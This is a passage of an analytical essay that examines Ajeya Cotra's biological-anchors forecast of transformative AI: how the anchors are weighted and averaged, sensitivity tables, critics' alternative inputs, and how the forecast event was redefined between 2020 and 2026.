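The upper bound fails if developers exceed the required computation without producing transformative AI. If effective compute kept growing 12-fold a year, it would reach the medium-horizon median in 2030 and the long-horizon median, 10^38 FLOP, around the end of 2033. Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, provided developers also had the data and training tasks. If they had both and still failed, that would be strong evidence against her estimate, but if they lacked the training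 tasks, she could attribute the failure to that shortage and the test would be inconclusive.

Shah claims only that the computing-based approach is better than the alternatives, so proving him wrong would require a better alternative. The most obvious candidate is to extrapolate METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, which need no figures from biology. Shah already relies on those measurements alongside the anchors.

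## How the estimates are weighted, and what counts as the forecast coming true

Readers who think biology can inform the forecast still have to decide how much to trust each anchor and what event the forecast date refers to. Cotra made both choices by judgement, and either can move the median date by ten years or more.

### When averaging helps

Cotra did not average the six computing requirements. For each year she estimated the chance, under each anchor, that a developer could afford the training, and combined these chances using the anchors' weights:

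P = 0.05 P(lifetime) + 0.20 P(short) + 0.10 P(genome) + 0.30 P(medium) + 0.15 P(long) + 0.10 P(evolution)

The remaining 10 per cent stands for "none of these" and adds nothing in any year.

Averaging improves an estimate when several noisy measurements concern the same quantity. If six kitchen scales each err by about 10 per cent, independently of one another, their average errs by about 4 per cent. It helps less when the scales share a fault:

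Error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here n is the number of scales, σ is the typical error of a single scale, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.5, the average of the six scales still has a typical error of nearly 8 per cent.

The anchors are rival accounts of how much computing is enough, so they shouldn't be averaged like readings from several scales. A parcel that will come either by air in two days or by sea in forty is very unlikely to arrive on day 21. It makes more sense to keep both dates, each with its probability, as Cotra's formula does. This shows how uncertain the date is but doesn't make it more accurate, and it works only if each weight is justified. A baseless anchor with a weight of 10 per cent can shift the probability for a given year by up to ten percentage points. All six anchors also use the same price and budget curves, so changing the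 weights can't reduce an error in those curves.

The LessWrong critic of Alexander's retrospective imagines a chief economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent, but whose range runs from a collapse if Christ returns to an enormous boom if aliens share their technology. The extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would stop trusting the economist's middle figures too. The critic admits to exaggerating, and has in mind the nematodes in the evolution anchor. Cotra had a better reason for that anchor than the comparison suggests, because she included it as a compute-heavy fallback in case routes needing less compute fail. The complaint fits the genome anchor better, because she doubted it herself and still gave it 10 per cent.

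### Do the extremes cancel out?

Astral Codex Ten defends the weighting by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. A rough reconstruction of Cotra's model can test this. It gives each anchor a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on her median, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, and applies her growth rates and ceilings. Every version keeps 10 per cent of the weight on "none of these".

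| Anchors included | By 2031 | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10% | 22% | 2047 | 82% |
| All except lifetime and evolution | 8% | 21% | 2045 | 86% |
| Medium horizon only | 3% | 14% | 2046 | 88% |
| Short horizon only | 23% | 48% | 2036 | 90% |
| Long horizon only | under 1% | 1% | 2065 | 74% |

With all six anchors, the reconstruction comes close to Cotra's published probabilities of 10 per cent by 2031 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Its median is five years earlier than her 2052, partly because it applies her ceilings abruptly. The differences between rows are therefore more reliable than the dates.

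Alexander is right about the median, because Cotra put 35 per cent of the weight on anchors that need less computing than the medium-horizon one, and 35 per cent on anchors that need more or on "none of these". The middle of the combined distribution therefore had to fall within the medium-horizon anchor. This doesn't show whether that anchor is correct.

Without the other anchors, the probability of transformative AI by 2031 falls by more than two thirds, and early dates affect planning most.

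Alexander also thinks the choice between horizon lengths matters little compared with the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's weights on the horizon lengths mattered so much in 2020 partly because her growth rates were so slow, which put the short- and long-horizon medians 29 years apart. At the measured growth of 10.7× a year that Alexander cites, the seven orders of magnitude between those two anchors take less than seven years to cross.

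### Single values for the growth rates

A small example illustrates Hobbhahn's objection to Cotra's fixed growth rates. Suppose the largest training run is 11 orders of magnitude short of the requirement, give or take 2.5. The wait in years is this gap divided by the logarithm of the annual growth rate of effective compute. In the first case, that rate is 3×. In the second, it might also be 2× or 5×.

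| Yearly growth | Gap of 8.5 orders | Gap of 11 orders | Gap of 13.5 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 28 years | 37 years | 45 years |
| 3× | 18 years | 23 years | 28 years |
| 5× | 12 years | 16 years | 19 years |

A forecaster who is sure of 3× expects a wait of 18 to 28 years, while one who is unsure expects 12 to 45. If all nine cases are equally likely, the median is 23 years for both, but only the unsure forecaster thinks the wait could be less than 15 years.

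Entering ranges would therefore not have corrected Cotra's median by itself, but it would have warned readers that a much earlier date was possible. The forecast assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3× a year, while later estimates give about 3×. Over ten years, that error alone amounts to 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than the standard deviation of an anchor in the reconstruction above.

Cotra did publish alternative settings, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects:

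| Transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's earliest and latest medians were 50 years apart, which shows how much the forecast depended on inputs that she considered open to reasonable disagreement. The range still did not start early enough, because even her aggressive median was 2040.

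Hobbhahn had criticised Cotra's model as overconfident, but his own version gives a narrower range of dates. His best-guess inputs give a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2025 and a 75 per cent chance by 2052, a span of 27 years. On Cotra's inputs the same span is 53 years, from about 2032 to 2085. His range is narrower because faster growth turns the same uncertainty about FLOP into fewer years. He knew that his version still used fixed rates, so he separately gave a personal estimate, with a median of 2041, that allowed for wars, recessions and unknown problems. By December 2023 he had dropped the extra caution and expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier.

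### The same spreadsheet with other inputs

Kokotajlo's inputs moved the median to about 2030. In the reconstruction, with Cotra's price and budget curves, that median implies that roughly 10^29 FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. This is more than five orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor, but close to the 2×10^29 FLOP for a brain-sized language model with a one-second horizon. With faster growth rates, the requirement could be higher and the median would still be 2030.

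On a favourable reading, this flexibility makes the spreadsheet useful. Kokotajlo compared Cotra's framework to climate models, and thought it a mistake to average its date with one from, say, economic trends. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* records that he wanted people to put everything they knew into one version of the model. Two people whose forecasts differ by 20 years can then find out whether they disagree about horizon length, the brain or budgets.

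The unfavourable reading is that users get back the beliefs they started with. Another participant in that discussion thought it strange that Kokotajlo described his later forecasts as building on Cotra's. The LessWrong critic notes that Kokotajlo discarded the biological anchors and supplied his own estimate of the computing power needed, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Each reading is right about a different part of the forecast. Crox checked the growth rates against measurements when rerunning Davidson's model, but there is no such check yet for the computing requirement. The spreadsheet's median of 2030 is therefore a consistent statement of Kokotajlo's views, but it is no stronger as independent evidence for 2030 than Cotra's result was for 2050.

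A reader of the retrospective suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander doubted this because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little choice. But Cotra's 2022 revision shortened her forecast by ten years mainly through other inputs, which shows that she had room to adjust those, though not that pressure influenced her.

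### Caution and reputation

Karnofsky also applied judgement after the calculation, lowering his probability for 2060 to 50 per cent because of the burden of proof. A burden of proof determines who has to make the argument in a debate, and isn't evidence about when something will happen. His adjustment makes sense as an allowance for undetected mistakes in the argument, which should move a forecaster part of the way back to what the other evidence implies. But it would be double counting if he had already allowed for how unusual the prediction was. Cotra had already assumed, out of caution, that algorithmic progress would be slower than the published rate. Both adjustments make the forecast later, so they add up instead of cancelling out as random errors do.

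In 2022 Cotra described pressures that could bias her forecast in either direction. Large changes to it would make people think less of her earlier judgement, and holding out some hope that she had been right might do the most for her reputation, so she thought she could move too slowly towards early dates. But most of the people around her already expected AI soon, which helped to justify their choice of career and hers. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too early. She also noticed that she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress.

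Her later forecasts are some evidence of slow updating. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, relying on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Extrapolating from the pace of 2025 alone would have given her 54 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a March post in Planned Obsolescence, which she edits, she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and raised her guess to more than 100. In her forecasts a year earlier, however, she had overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark she was asked about, while greatly underestimating AI companies' revenue, according to her review in the same newsletter.

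### The lower bar of 2022

Cotra's 2022 revision changed both her forecast and the event being forecast. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough for AI to be transformative.

| Probability | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
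| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her chance for 2036 rose from 15 to 35 per cent. She expressed the size of the change as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

To justify the change, what she had learned and thought through since 2020 would have to be three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations rather than to events. Part of it also came from the easier target, but the exact share is unknown because she did not publish a new estimate for the old target.

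Readers questioned why the new forecast gives transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance of arriving in each year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 per cent a year in the following decade. Someone who accepted the forecast and saw no transformative AI by 2040 would have to put the chance of it arriving in the next ten years at only 20 per cent. Cotra answered that the growth in spending could not last. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, budgets would be hard to raise much further, and each additional year would add less. Spending has since grown much faster than she assumed, so by her reasoning the most likely years should come earlier.

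### Which event should happen by 2050?

Cotra's original definition requires software that would speed up economic growth tenfold, to 20 to 30 per cent a year, if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. That is demanding, since most economists would consider even 6 per cent a year implausible this century. One participant in the December 2025 discussion thinks a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for software that meets this definition, and gives 2045 as a personal median.

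The date when transformative AI arrives then depends largely on how the "if" in the definition is read. If it sets aside all delay in adoption, transformative AI arrives when the software is capable enough, even if companies take years to buy it. If it covers only the willingness to use AI, the world must also build the robots, factories and power stations that such growth requires before transformative AI counts as having arrived. A forecaster who waits for the growth to appear in economic statistics will date the event later still. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests a naive median of about ten years for AI to spread through the economy. The personal computer took about 20, but AI has so far spread faster, and it could help to organise its own adoption.

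Differences in definition also affect other forecasts. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. These figures are not directly comparable with Cotra's 2050, because they cover neither adoption nor most physical work.

By 2026 Cotra had concluded that "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for human-level AI, was too vague for such forecasts. People were already arguing about whether Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of it, as she noted in Planned Obsolescence. When powerful AI may be only a few years away, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She proposed asking what would happen to a field if all the people left:

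- Adequacy means that AI could still make some progress alone. Farm machinery fails this test, because without people it would stand idle, even though farming without machinery would lose most of its output too.
- Parity means that losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people.
- Supremacy means that the field would move faster without people, as chess does now.

She applies these tests to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. The table lists the medians she has given over the years for different events. The two from 2026 come from Redwood Research.

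| Forecast made in | Event | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold | about 2050 |
| 2022 | AI that automates most AI research | about 2040 |
| 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | about 2036 |
| 2026 | Parity in AI research | early 2030 |
| 2026 | Parity in AI production | mid-2032 |

The date moved from 2050 to 2040 partly because the event being forecast changed and partly because Cotra's opinion did. The move from 2040 to 2030 is mostly a change of opinion, because both dates are for AI that does much of the work of AI research. Of the events forecast recently, parity in production is the closest to the original one, since it requires AI to run factories and build power plants. If it comes in 2032, growth on the scale of the original definition could plausibly follow well before 2050. The 2050 median is therefore defensible only if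 physical industry takes much longer to automate than Cotra now expects.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can be longer than the median wait between them. Redwood Research's median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but its median wait between the two, if research parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. A small chance of very long delays at each step makes the second median date later. For the same reason, a forecaster cannot simply add Alexander's ten years to a date for capable AI.

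Even with an agreed definition, one outcome provides only limited evidence about a median. Cotra's 2020 model gave about a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, and Kokotajlo's inputs gave roughly 50 per cent. If it arrives by then, that favours his inputs over hers by about five to one, but if it doesn't, that favours hers by only about 1.8 to one (0.9 / 0.5), which is weak evidence.

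Karnofsky now gives better than even odds of transformative AI by about 2031. He accepts that his earlier dates may count as bad forecasts, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

Cotra's statements in November 2026 suggest that she may already expect earlier dates than the medians she gave earlier in the year. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, she judged that the company had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. With "naively", she presents this as the result of extending a trend, which is much less confident than giving a median of 2027. But extreme superintelligence is a far higher bar than the automation of AI research, for which she gave 2040 four years earlier.
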